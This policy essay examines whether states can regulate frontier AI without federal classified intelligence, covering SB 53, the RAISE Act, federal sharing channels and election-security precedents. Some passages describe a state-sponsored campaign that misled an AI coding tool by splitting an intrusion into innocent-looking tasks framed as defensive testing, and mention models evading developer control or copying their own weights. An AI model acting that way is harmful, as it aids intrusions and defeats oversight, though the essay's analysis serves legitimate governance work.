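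The episode therefore suggests that access to classified intelligence does not ensure foresight, though it is only weak evidence that such intelligence is useless for regulating AI. Federal agencies had the intelligence, early access to the model and a presidential order on the subject, yet the government made a hurried decision and reversed it within three weeks. The reversal does not prove that the decision was wrong, since Anthropic had changed its safeguards in the meantime. But the episode gives states little reason to assume that a government with classified information will always set the better-calibrated rule.

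Federal authorities could clearly act faster than states. The Commerce Department took two models offline with a letter, on the day it arrived. No state could have done this under the laws then in force. SB 53, for example, gives California no emergency power to suspend a model. California probably would not have received an incident report either, because the known jailbreak had injured nobody and involved neither theft of the model nor deception by it.

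This advantage came from legal authority, not secret information. A state legislature could give an official the power to suspend a model in an emergency, including on the basis of a report like Amazon's. But a suspension limited to one state might not achieve much, and a nationwide one would invite a constitutional challenge. States also lack the federal government's control over exports.

Acting quickly also caused harm. Defenders using the models to repair software lost access along with everybody else, and Axios reports that the withdrawal hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. Bullock wants Congress to replace such improvised action with a proper legal process. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

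### When the federal threshold is secret

Suppose California wanted to require extra security for every model that the federal government considers dangerous at hacking. The legislature could write a law that applied to "covered frontier models" without knowing the threshold. The attorney general would then have to find out which models were covered, and the developers who knew might not be free to say. The legislature could not copy the threshold into state law. SB 1047 relied on borrowing federal standards, and the secrecy prevents that for at least this one.

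It will also affect California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which must take federal thresholds into account. The reviewers will presumably not have access to the federal government's main threshold for cyber capabilities. They could recommend raising or lowering the limit on computing power without knowing whether the change would bring state law closer to the federal standard.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) includes a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 among its examples of the government's informal process, so an outsider might guess from a delayed release that a model was covered. But a company can delay a model for many reasons, including a shortage of computing power, and a court could hardly enforce a law on the basis of such a guess.

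This is the strongest version of the access argument in cybersecurity, but it does not show that a state cannot make sound rules, because a state may not need to match the federal threshold. A disclosure law like SB 53 can work regardless of the score the NSA director has chosen. State legislators could also set their own cyber threshold. It might be badly chosen or burden companies with a second standard, but a state with good engineers could base it on tests of what models can do.

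The government could also make its threshold public without revealing its tests. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the assessment methods stayed classified. She suggests that officials keep their cyber benchmarks secret but publish a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so developers know when to expect a review. States could use the same measure.

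Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the framework is mainly a way to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could be valuable for attack and defense and which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to hide the test questions and detailed results, because developers could otherwise train models to do well or badly on the tests, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack the NSA takes seriously. It is a weaker reason to hide that a particular model is covered. Knowing this might help a foreign spy decide which model to steal, but developers already advertise their most capable models.

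### The public evidence on hacking

Other organizations published much of what a state would need for a basic assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack with 32 steps. The model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A version saved later in the model's development did so in 6 of 10.

Each version made only ten attempts, so chance could easily account for much of the difference between them, and the results are weak evidence of how fast the model was improving. They are much better evidence that it could sometimes complete a long attack. A simulation also cannot show how often the model would succeed against a real organization with staff trying to stop it. The British government evidently thought the results were safe to publish, and despite their limits, a legislator could reasonably rely on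 them to decide that developers should test for this ability and protect the models that have it.

On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI publicly named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level is defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the published document that sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and how it will respond to them. State officials thus learned of the designation at the same time as the public.

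Because SB 53 binds OpenAI to its published framework, the attorney general could check whether the company had handled a Critical model as promised. But OpenAI wrote the standard and applied it to its own product, as Anthropic did with its biology thresholds. Another company might use a different word for the same capability, or set its highest level beyond anything its models can do. The designation also does not establish whether Astra crossed the federal threshold, although it would be surprising if a model OpenAI considers Critical did not.

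Federal agencies still publish some advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for when AI agents act without instructions during training or testing and get around their operators' controls. Developers following them would watch for unexpected activity, confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work, and notify the government. The NSA helped write this guidance, so a state that made the practices compulsory might benefit from classified knowledge.

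N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish-language article based on Associated Press reporting, reports that CAISI stopped publishing its research on AI safety. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has no permanent director. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Until CAISI resumes publishing them, state officials who want a government's test results for an American model will have to rely mainly on the British institute.

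## Foreign espionage: who learns of it first

A foreign government can use an AI developer's models to spy on others, or it can steal the developer's technology. In two well-documented cases, a company found the first evidence in its own records. States may therefore depend less on Washington to learn of espionage than one would expect, given that federal agencies hold most of the secret information about it.

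### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and alerted affected organizations and authorities. On November 13 it published a report attributing the operation, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002.

By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The hackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people intervened at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Claude sometimes reported finding login details that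 did not work.

Anthropic could learn most of this from its own account records. It had the hackers' instructions to Claude, which an intelligence agency would normally have to work hard to get. The records were weaker evidence of who the hackers were. Anthropic did not explain how it had identified them as a Chinese state group, and it published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could have used to check. Its records also could not show who had ordered the campaign, what the group wanted next, or what it was doing with other companies' models.

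State officials presumably learned of the campaign from the November report, unless their own agencies were among the targets. Two months is a long delay for anyone defending a state's computer networks, but it made little difference to a legislator deciding whether to require developers to report such misuse. The public report contained most of the information needed for that decision.

Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would not have required Anthropic to report the campaign, and neither would the New York and Illinois laws. Nobody is known to have been hurt, the hackers did not steal Claude's weights, and Claude, which the hackers had tricked, did not deceive Anthropic. If the damage had passed $1 billion, Anthropic could still have argued that the hackers' decisions amounted to "meaningful human oversight," which would exclude a cyberattack from the definition of catastrophic risk.

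### The Ding case

According to federal prosecutors, Google software engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022. The files described the chips, networks and software in the data centers where Google trains AI models. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. The first indictment covered more than 500 files. During this period he also founded an AI company in China.

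Google's network records included these uploads, but the company did not discover them for about nineteen months. In early December 2023 it detected some later uploads that Ding had made from China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

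FBI agents searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024. The Justice Department made the case public when it announced his arrest on March 6, nearly two years after the copying began. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. Their evidence included his application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he wrote of helping China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. They could present this in open court. They did not have to prove that a Chinese official had asked for the files. Finding out whether one had, or whether anyone had approached other Google engineers, would probably take intelligence.

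Intelligence might have exposed Ding sooner. If a federal agency had known about his company in China, it could have warned Google, which could have checked his uploads. Instead, his pitch to investors led Google to search his history, and the uploads had been in Google's records all along.

Stealing trade secrets is also a crime in California, so a state prosecutor could have brought a case on much of the same evidence. But the prosecutor would first have had to learn of the theft. SB 53 would not have helped, even if it had been in force, because its rule on theft covers only model weights and Ding took designs for the computing systems used to train models.

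### How much an outsider can know about attackers

The research organization RAND has published some of the most detailed unclassified work on who might attack AI developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) divides threat information into three levels.

- Strategic information covers long-term trends, such as whether foreign governments are targeting frontier models and how much effort they are making.
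- Operational information covers particular campaigns and the methods attackers use in them.
- Tactical information covers immediate signs of an attack, such as a malicious program or a suspicious internet address.

Companies can often obtain tactical information themselves. Mitch and colleagues include foreign hackers' misuse of American AI products in the tactical information that developers and the government could share. Anthropic had this kind of information about GTG-1002.

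Federal agencies publish some operational information that state officials can read without a clearance. In 2023 they issued an alert about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that was targeting American infrastructure, and in October 2024 they described how Iranian hackers were guessing passwords to break into critical networks.

Strategic information is the hardest for outsiders to get. Mitch and colleagues think the federal government may be especially well placed to know about espionage by foreign states, and that private companies may lack the data or classified intelligence to judge how likely various kinds of attack are. One industry expert they interviewed complained that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often find themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. If this view is typical, developers and state officials lack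 much the same information.

An earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), ranks attackers in five categories by skill and resources, without using classified information. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The fourth is an ordinary operation by a leading cyber power, roughly equivalent to 100 people working for a year with $10 million. The fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable governments, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

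A legislator can use these categories to understand what a foreign intelligence service could do. The main difference between the top two is how badly a government wants the model, and RAND cannot tell from public evidence whether China, for example, now treats stealing a particular company's weights as a top priority. The access argument is sound here, because an intelligence agency might know, and that knowledge would help a state that wanted to require protection against the attackers a company actually faces.

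But a government can also base security rules on how much harm a theft or tampering could do. Mitch and colleagues sketch a federal licensing plan in which developers of models for government use would need stronger protection for models that handle more sensitive data. Another of their plans would cover all high-risk developers and increase their security duties with the computing power used to train a model. Neither plan requires regulators to know which foreign service is trying to break in. However, a rule based only on possible harm may impose heavy costs on a company that no capable attacker is interested in, or require too little protection at one that is under constant attack.

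Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing secret warnings with developers by giving some of their staff clearances or by writing tear lines for them. In their example, intelligence agencies write a tear line about fraudulent emails aimed at AI companies, and a lead federal agency passes it to them. The companies check their systems and report what they find, even if it is nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names and sends the combined results back to the intelligence agencies. State officials have no part in this exchange, although a state could ask a company what it found.

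### Stolen weights in the three state laws

A company that discovers a theft of its model weights may have no duty to tell any state, because the theft has to be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury." This condition appears in the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and a Senate amendment to SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly. Illinois's final law kept the condition, since the three states' definitions are identical.

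Earlier versions in California and New York were broader.

| Measure | When a theft of weights had to be reported |
|---|---|
| SB 53 before its late amendments | No condition of death or injury |
| SB 53 as enacted | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| RAISE Act as first signed, December 2025 | If it showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
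| Illinois SB 315 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |

The condition was added by late amendments to the California bill, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited opponents' concerns, not classified information, when it explained those amendments. New York's original act covered the compromise or release of weights if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The 2026 amendment repealed that version and adopted California's wording.

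There is a case for some condition on reporting, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee who opens the wrong folder, and a small state office might receive many unimportant reports. But New York's original wording could have excluded those reports without requiring that anyone be hurt. A developer could have used its own test results to judge whether a stolen model would be dangerous in the hands of someone able to remove its safeguards.

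The enacted wording makes the duty to report depend on information the developer is unlikely to have. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and later uses them to plan a deadly attack, the developer may find evidence of the copying in its logs, but not of what the service did with the model on its own computers. Even in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline, the developer may not have the facts to support that belief. Unless a government agency or a journalist connected the deaths to the stolen model, the company might never have to report.

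The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not fill this gap, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights isn't one until someone has been hurt. Read literally, the rule would not require a company to warn the police about a theft that was likely to get people killed next week. (A responsible company presumably would.)

A theft could also count as harm from a catastrophic risk if it caused more than $1 billion in property loss, but only if the loss came from an incident in which the model itself did something listed in the definition, such as evading its developer's control. Weights might qualify as property, since California and New York define property to include intangible property. Even so, the definition would not cover a spy who copied the weights, though it might cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server.

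State officials could still hear of a theft in other ways, such as through a whistleblower report in California or Illinois. California's attorney general could investigate a company whose weights were stolen because it had neglected its published security practices, but would need to know about the theft first.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed SB 53, raised a different concern about foreign spies. They warned in a letter, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the Office of Emergency Services would have to protect companies' confidential risk summaries from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors." The concern is reasonable, because a state office that collects sensitive information about frontier models becomes worth hacking. A short notice that someone has stolen a model's weights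 would be much less useful to a spy than the summaries. But it could still reveal that the company had noticed the theft, which the FBI might want to keep quiet while it watched the thief. A legislature could address this by letting federal investigators request a delay.

Congress or a federal agency might require developers to report stolen weights to the federal government. All three states can accept suitable federal reporting rules in place of their own, but the New York State Senate's text requires a developer using this option to send New York copies of its federal incident reports when it files them. If the federal rules covered thefts in which nobody had been hurt, New York would learn of them as soon as the federal government did. California's law does not require developers to send the state copies.

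## The channels that carry federal threat information to states

Defenders of state AI laws point out that the federal government already sends threat information to states through several channels. Congress and successive presidents created these channels to help police, health officials and network defenders deal with attacks, not to help regulators write rules for companies. Some of the channels lost funding or lapsed in 2025 and 2026.

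### The Homeland Security Act

Congress set out the basic rules in section 892 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Facilitating homeland security information sharing procedures*. Federal agencies must share "homeland security information" with appropriate state and local personnel. If the information is classified, agencies must decide whether and how to remove the classified parts and who may receive the rest, which gives tear lines a basis in statute. They must also send an assessment of the information's credibility, which partly makes up for the missing details about sources. Agencies may share information that is still classified to the extent the president considers necessary, and Congress suggested clearances for state personnel as one way to do this.

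Section 892 covers only information related to terrorism. State recipients must be involved in preventing, preparing for or responding to terrorist attacks. They include governors, police, firefighters, health professionals and emergency managers. A report that extremists were using a frontier model to grow a pathogen would clearly qualify. A report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model's weights probably would not, unless the service expected to pass them to terrorists. A finding that a model had evaded its developer's control probably would not qualify either. Agencies could still share such reports under other authority, but section 892 does not require them to.

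Even for terrorism, states can do little to enforce the duty. In a 2003 order, President George W. Bush assigned most of the president's functions under the section to the secretary of homeland security. Under the order, decisions on whether a state official may see classified information are discretionary and "not subject to review or appeal." Agencies do not seem to publish how many tear lines they send to states or how many requests they refuse, so it is hard to judge how well the system works.

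### Clearances and secure rooms

Executive Order 13549, the Obama administration's 2010 order on classified information for states, covers facilities as well as people. A state facility may keep documents classified no higher than Secret, unless a federal agency runs it full time. The Department of Homeland Security or another agency must inspect and accredit the facility, and the head of the state body must sign a security agreement. A regulator with a Secret clearance but no accredited room would have to read the documents elsewhere.

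Once an agency clears a state official, all other agencies must accept the clearance. The sponsoring agency must check periodically that the official still needs it. The order also allows clearances for some people outside government, including experts chosen to help protect critical infrastructure. A university computer scientist who advised a state on defending its power grid might qualify, but one who advised it on AI legislation would have a weaker case.

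The order has no expiry date, but agencies implement it only as far as their budgets allow. In practice, access depends on whether an agency will sponsor someone, as agencies did for state election officials after 2016. A state that wanted clearances for its AI regulators would have to persuade an agency that the regulators' work was a similar priority.

### Fusion centers

States and cities run about 80 fusion centers. Under the U.S. Code's *Department of Homeland Security State, Local, and Regional Fusion Center Initiative*, the Department of Homeland Security supports these centers and posts intelligence officers to them. The centers cover ordinary crime as well as terrorism, so they can look into a hacking group or a theft that section 892 does not cover. Police officers and analysts are the main users, and many centers have a terminal for reading information classified up to Secret.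 In turn, the U.S. Code's *Homeland Security Information Sharing Fellows Program* sends state and local law enforcement personnel to work in the department.

The posted federal officers may be more useful to a state than the documents. If a developer reported that a model had tried to send files to an outside server, the officer could check the server's address against classified records. The officer might be able to tell the regulator only that the report was urgent, but that would often be enough for an office deciding which reports to read first.

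The federal intelligence officers at state fusion centers belong to the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. In July 2025 the department planned to cut the office from about 1,000 employees to 275, but it paused the plan that month after police organizations objected. If the officers left, the states would keep the centers, which they own, but would lose the colleagues who can search federal systems and ask for a releasable version of a report.

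### Cybersecurity channels

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is a nonprofit that warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. When one member discovers a new threat, the center alerts the others. Its members mostly use unclassified technical information to defend their own networks. A state could learn from the alerts that attackers had begun using AI in a new way, but usually not which model they used or whether its developer had been careless.

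The center was free until 2025, and more than 18,500 government bodies used it. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut $10 million, about half the center's budget, in March 2025, and that the rest of the center's federal money ended that September. The center now charges for membership, and sixteen states have bought memberships that cover every level of government within their borders. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) describes a June proposal by Senator Mark Warner to restore the center's federal funding. The center still had no direct federal funding in November. States can use federal cybersecurity grants to pay for membership, according to *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, an announcement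 by the center's parent organization, the Center for Internet Security.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, and ways of defending against it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that Congress wanted to encourage sharing among companies and federal, state, local and tribal governments. The act shields participants from some lawsuits and exempts what they share from state open-records laws. Federal agencies can share unclassified technical information with states generally, but classified information only with recipients who have clearances.

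Congress wrote the act to last ten years and has since kept it alive with short extensions.

| Date | What happened to the 2015 act |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | It expired |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed it through January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | After another brief lapse, the president signed an extension through September 30 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it through December 11 |

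Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the February extension was retroactive to the first expiry. The extension therefore protected companies that had kept sharing during the lapses, though they could not have known at the time that they would be covered. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defense bill that would renew the act through 2035, while the Senate's version has stalled. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address his free-speech concerns.

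The act's future also affects Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House set up under its June 2026 order. In a letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations told House leaders that the program would be "fundamentally at risk" without the act. The associations were lobbying for renewal, but they said the administration itself believed that Gold Eagle depends on the act's protections.

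A state that runs a utility might be able to join Gold Eagle, but Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that companies should report active attacks through other channels. Gold Eagle would therefore be a poor place for a state to look for news of an AI model that had escaped its developer's control.

### The proposed AI center

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create an information-sharing center for AI security. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported in February 2026 that the center still had no timeline. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said a draft memo was circulating among the agencies. He called the memo "pre-decisional," according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), and said officials were considering several options. The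 government does not appear to have announced a launch by mid-November 2026, so states cannot yet rely on this channel.

It is also unclear whether states could join. The plan calls for sharing AI threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors," which could include a state as the operator of a water system or an emergency service, but it does not mention state AI regulators. AI companies might also object to including these regulators, since a company would be less willing to describe a security failure to an office that could report it to a state attorney general.

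The administration has created other bodies in the meantime. In July 2026, CISA set up a group of advisory councils called ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the group as a way to share information with public and private owners of infrastructure, which again offers states a role as owners. A presidential task force on AI met on November 12 and discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But CISA, the agency with the closest working ties to state cybersecurity staff, is not a member. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*) that its absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators.

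### Which state offices are connected

The offices that receive AI incident reports differ in how close they are to these channels.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Who runs the main state fusion center | Office of Emergency Services, Highway Patrol and state Department of Justice | State Police | State Police |
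| Recipient's own homeland security role | Yes | No | Yes, for the emergency agency |

California has the best arrangement. Its Office of Emergency Services helps run the State Threat Assessment Center, the state's main fusion center, and leads the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which by statute includes representatives of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The office's deputy director of homeland security told legislators in August that the Hugging Face intrusion did not require a report, so the people handling SB 53 seem to work close to people with federal contacts. California's Department of Justice, headed by the attorney general, is also a partner in the fusion center. Working in the same organization makes it easier for these officials to ask for a particular document, but does not give them access to it.

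New York's Department of Financial Services, like the Illinois agency, would have to go through the State Police to reach its state's fusion center. It has experience with cybersecurity because it supervises banks and insurers, requires them to report cyber incidents, and has advised them to review how quickly they repair flaws now that AI can find them faster. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* suggests that the Treasury, which helps run Gold Eagle, may concentrate first on financial institutions. The department might therefore hear about some cyber risks from the banks it regulates, but it would be less likely to hear about a biological threat.

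States are also developing their own sources. In August 2026 Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to find flaws and respond to incidents across California's state systems and critical infrastructure. California will own whatever the program discovers on state networks and will not need federal permission to use it.

### How a warning would reach California

Suppose a federal intelligence agency learns from an informant that an extremist group has bypassed a particular frontier model's safeguards and is using the model to learn how to grow a pathogen. The agency classifies the report as Secret. Section 892 applies because the report concerns terrorism, and California is better connected than most states. The report would still need a series of approvals.

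1. The agency that wrote the report decides whether California should have it, and in what form. It may prefer to tell only the FBI and the developer.
2. If the agency writes a tear line, it decides what to leave in. Intelligence agencies' privacy rules usually hide the names of American companies as well as American citizens, so the tear line might mention only "a U.S. AI company." Someone would have to justify naming the developer.
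3. The Department of Homeland Security or the FBI sends the report to the State Threat Assessment Center. To read the classified version, an analyst there needs a clearance, a need to know and an accredited room.
4. The analyst wants to show the report to the staff who handle SB 53 incident reports. For the classified version, a federal agency must have cleared those staff members and accepted that their work requires it. For the tear line, the agency's handling instructions must allow them to see it.
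5. The attorney general's lawyers, who would enforce SB 53, need the same permissions. A federal agency might refuse because it sees a lawsuit against a company as outside the counterterrorism purpose for which it shared the report.
6. Before the state can quote the report to the developer, in a regulation or in court, the originating agency must declassify it or approve its release.

If an attack seemed close, agencies could probably complete the first three steps within hours, and an agency head could waive the clearance requirement. Police and hospitals would then have what they needed. The later steps mainly help a regulator, and agencies have no obligation to hurry them or agree to them. In New York, the fourth step would also mean passing the report from the State Police to a financial regulator.

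A warning about espionage would be less likely to reach state regulators, because section 892 would not require anyone to share it. Federal agents would also be more likely to approach the developer first, since it would have the evidence.

### Secret evidence in rules and lawsuits

Even if state officials had all the clearances they wanted, they would have trouble acting on what they read, because a state agency must usually justify a rule with evidence that the public can examine. New York's administrative procedure law, for example, requires an agency to explain why a rule is necessary and to cite the studies it relied on. This matters most under the RAISE Act, which lets the Department of Financial Services write rules. In California, even an emergency regulation normally needs a written description of the specific facts that make it necessary. An official who wrote only that "classified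 information shows a danger" would risk having a court strike down the rule.

A state has to disclose even more to penalize a developer. Its attorney general must prove that the developer broke the law, and due process generally entitles the developer to see and challenge the evidence. If the only proof that a developer ignored a danger is a report classified Secret, the state would probably have to proceed without it or drop the case.

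Legislatures have more freedom, because a court reviewing ordinary economic regulation under the US Constitution asks only whether legislators could have had a rational basis for the law. They need not have had any evidence. A legislature could therefore act on a warning that its members could not describe in public. This would be riskier if a company challenged a duty to publish safety plans on free speech grounds, because a court might then require the state to show real evidence of a problem.

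Federal procedures for using or protecting secrets in court have limits. In federal criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge decide in a closed hearing which secrets the defense needs. Prosecutors may offer an unclassified summary instead, but only if it leaves the defendant substantially as able to mount a defense as the secret itself would. If it does not, and the government still refuses to disclose the secret, the judge may dismiss the charges. In civil cases, the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps a secret out of the case altogether, so the government cannot use it as evidence either.

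Some federal laws let the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the other side. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US economic sanctions, allows this when a court reviews a decision made under the act. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), after the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up its wind farms near a naval site, a federal appeals court held that the company was still entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. The government has more freedom with export controls, because Congress has exempted most decisions about them from the usual requirements for public procedure and judicial review. The Commerce Department could therefore order Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 without publishing its evidence.

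The TikTok case shows that classified evidence may contribute little even when the federal government has it. Members of Congress received classified briefings before passing the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The government then gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. Both the federal appeals court and the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record, without relying on the classified evidence, though Congress may have learned something important from its briefings.

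State agencies and courts have no general equivalent of these procedures. The Classified Information Procedures Act does not apply in state courts. Federal judges can see classified evidence in their cases without a clearance, but a state judge would need federal permission. A state court generally cannot force a federal agency to produce documents or witnesses. California's evidence law lets the state withhold some official information it received in confidence, and a judge may examine that information in private to decide whether the state may withhold it. But withheld information stays out of the case, so the attorney general cannot use it to prove a violation while hiding it from the company.

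A state could try to solve this problem by passing its own secret-evidence law, but federal officials would still control the classified documents and could refuse to let the court see them. The company could also argue that the procedure violated its right to due process, and a state that had never handled foreign intelligence would have a weaker claim to an exception than the federal government does.

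A secret warning is more useful as a lead. If a federal official told California's attorney general to look at how a certain developer handled a jailbreak in March, the attorney general could open an investigation and demand the developer's test results, internal messages and activity logs. Those records would be company information, and the state could use them in court without mentioning the warning.

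The terms on which a state receives a warning may prevent even this. Under section 892, the sharing procedures must limit how recipients pass information on, so that it isn't used for an unauthorized purpose, and an agency might consider a state penalty case unauthorized. The 2015 act lets a state use the technical information it receives under the act to help write certain cybersecurity rules, but not to regulate a company's "lawful activity," including through enforcement. A developer suspected of breaking SB 53 might not be acting lawfully, so this restriction may not protect it, but its lawyers would argue that it does. An attorney general who wanted to act on a federal warning would be safer getting the agency's written consent before sending the first subpoena.

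## State election officials after 2016: a test of clearances

In 2016, Russian government hackers probed election systems across the United States. Most of the state officials who ran those systems had no security clearance, and many did not learn who was responsible until the following year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then arranged clearances for them, although its 2012 directive had not listed election officials for sponsorship. State AI regulators are not listed either, which makes this the closest precedent for giving them access.

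### What federal agencies knew

State employees, not federal agents, discovered the first known breach. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), Illinois noticed unusual traffic on its voter registration website in mid-July 2016. An intruder had entered the site's database on June 23 and gained access to as many as 200,000 voter records. Illinois took the system offline on July 13 and told its legislature and attorney general on July 19. The FBI contacted the state about a week later. The committee found no evidence that the hackers changed any votes or voter records in Illinois or elsewhere.

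On August 18 the FBI sent state technical staff a list of internet addresses connected with the Illinois attack. DHS and MS-ISAC, the warning center for state and local governments, then asked states to search their logs for those addresses. The states' replies and the center's own sensors pointed to another 20 states. By late September, DHS analysts had concluded that Russian government hackers had potentially targeted election-related networks in 21 states.

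DHS depended heavily on the states for its count of 21 targeted states. US intelligence agencies see little of an attack on a state network because the law restricts their operations inside the country. If a state searched its logs carelessly, DHS could be left with no sign of an attack. The count was probably much too low, since DHS later judged that the hackers had scanned all 50 states. Federal analysts attributed the activity to Russia, partly by comparing the hackers' methods and servers with those of earlier Russian operations. State officials could not have worked that out from their own logs.

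Information also traveled slowly within the federal government. On an August 15 conference call, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson urged state election officials to strengthen their defenses. By his account, the government knew of no specific or credible threat to the election system at the time, and he did not think it yet knew about the Illinois breach. But the FBI had contacted Illinois about three weeks earlier. Johnson had all the clearances he needed but seems to have known less about the breach than the Illinois election board did.

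### Who received the warnings

The FBI's August alert gave technicians IP addresses to block but did not mention Russia. In October, federal agencies sent out more addresses, many of them unrelated to Russia, because DHS had decided to report too much rather than too little. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that neither DHS nor MS-ISAC told the states that a foreign government was behind the addresses. State technicians routinely saw thousands of suspicious addresses and treated these like any others. Very few state IT directors passed the alerts on to election officials.

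DHS gave a more favorable account of its efforts. One of its officials testified that it had held calls with the states' chief election officials in August, September and October. Johnson also announced on October 1 that hackers had scanned many state systems and entered a few, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019). Election officials therefore had public warning of an attack, but many did not know who the attacker was or that their own state was a target.

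Classification was only one reason for this. Analysts had less to tell in 2016 because their confidence that Russia was responsible developed over the next two years. Obama administration officials also feared that warnings would frighten voters and, as one of them put it, "do the Russians' work for them." And DHS at first treated the states like a hacked private company, sending an unclassified alert to whoever ran the network. It could have sent the same alert to the states' chief election officials, who did not need clearances to read it.

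Many state election officials first learned from the press or from a public Senate hearing on June 21, 2017, that Russia had scanned election systems in 21 states. At the hearing, a DHS official said that the owners of the affected systems knew about the scanning. Election officials who had heard nothing concluded that their states were not among the 21, and some issued press releases saying so. In September 2017, about a year after its analysts had identified the 21 states, DHS held a call with all 50 states and then called each one individually.

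### The designation and the clearances

In August 2016, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson proposed designating election systems as critical infrastructure, a status that gives their owners priority for voluntary federal help. Some states objected to what they saw as a federal takeover of elections, so he put the idea on hold. He made the designation on January 6, 2017, the day the government released a declassified report on Russian interference, and instructed DHS to grant security clearances to election officials where appropriate. In February, the National Association of Secretaries of State voted to oppose the designation, according to *Election Security* (2020), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO.

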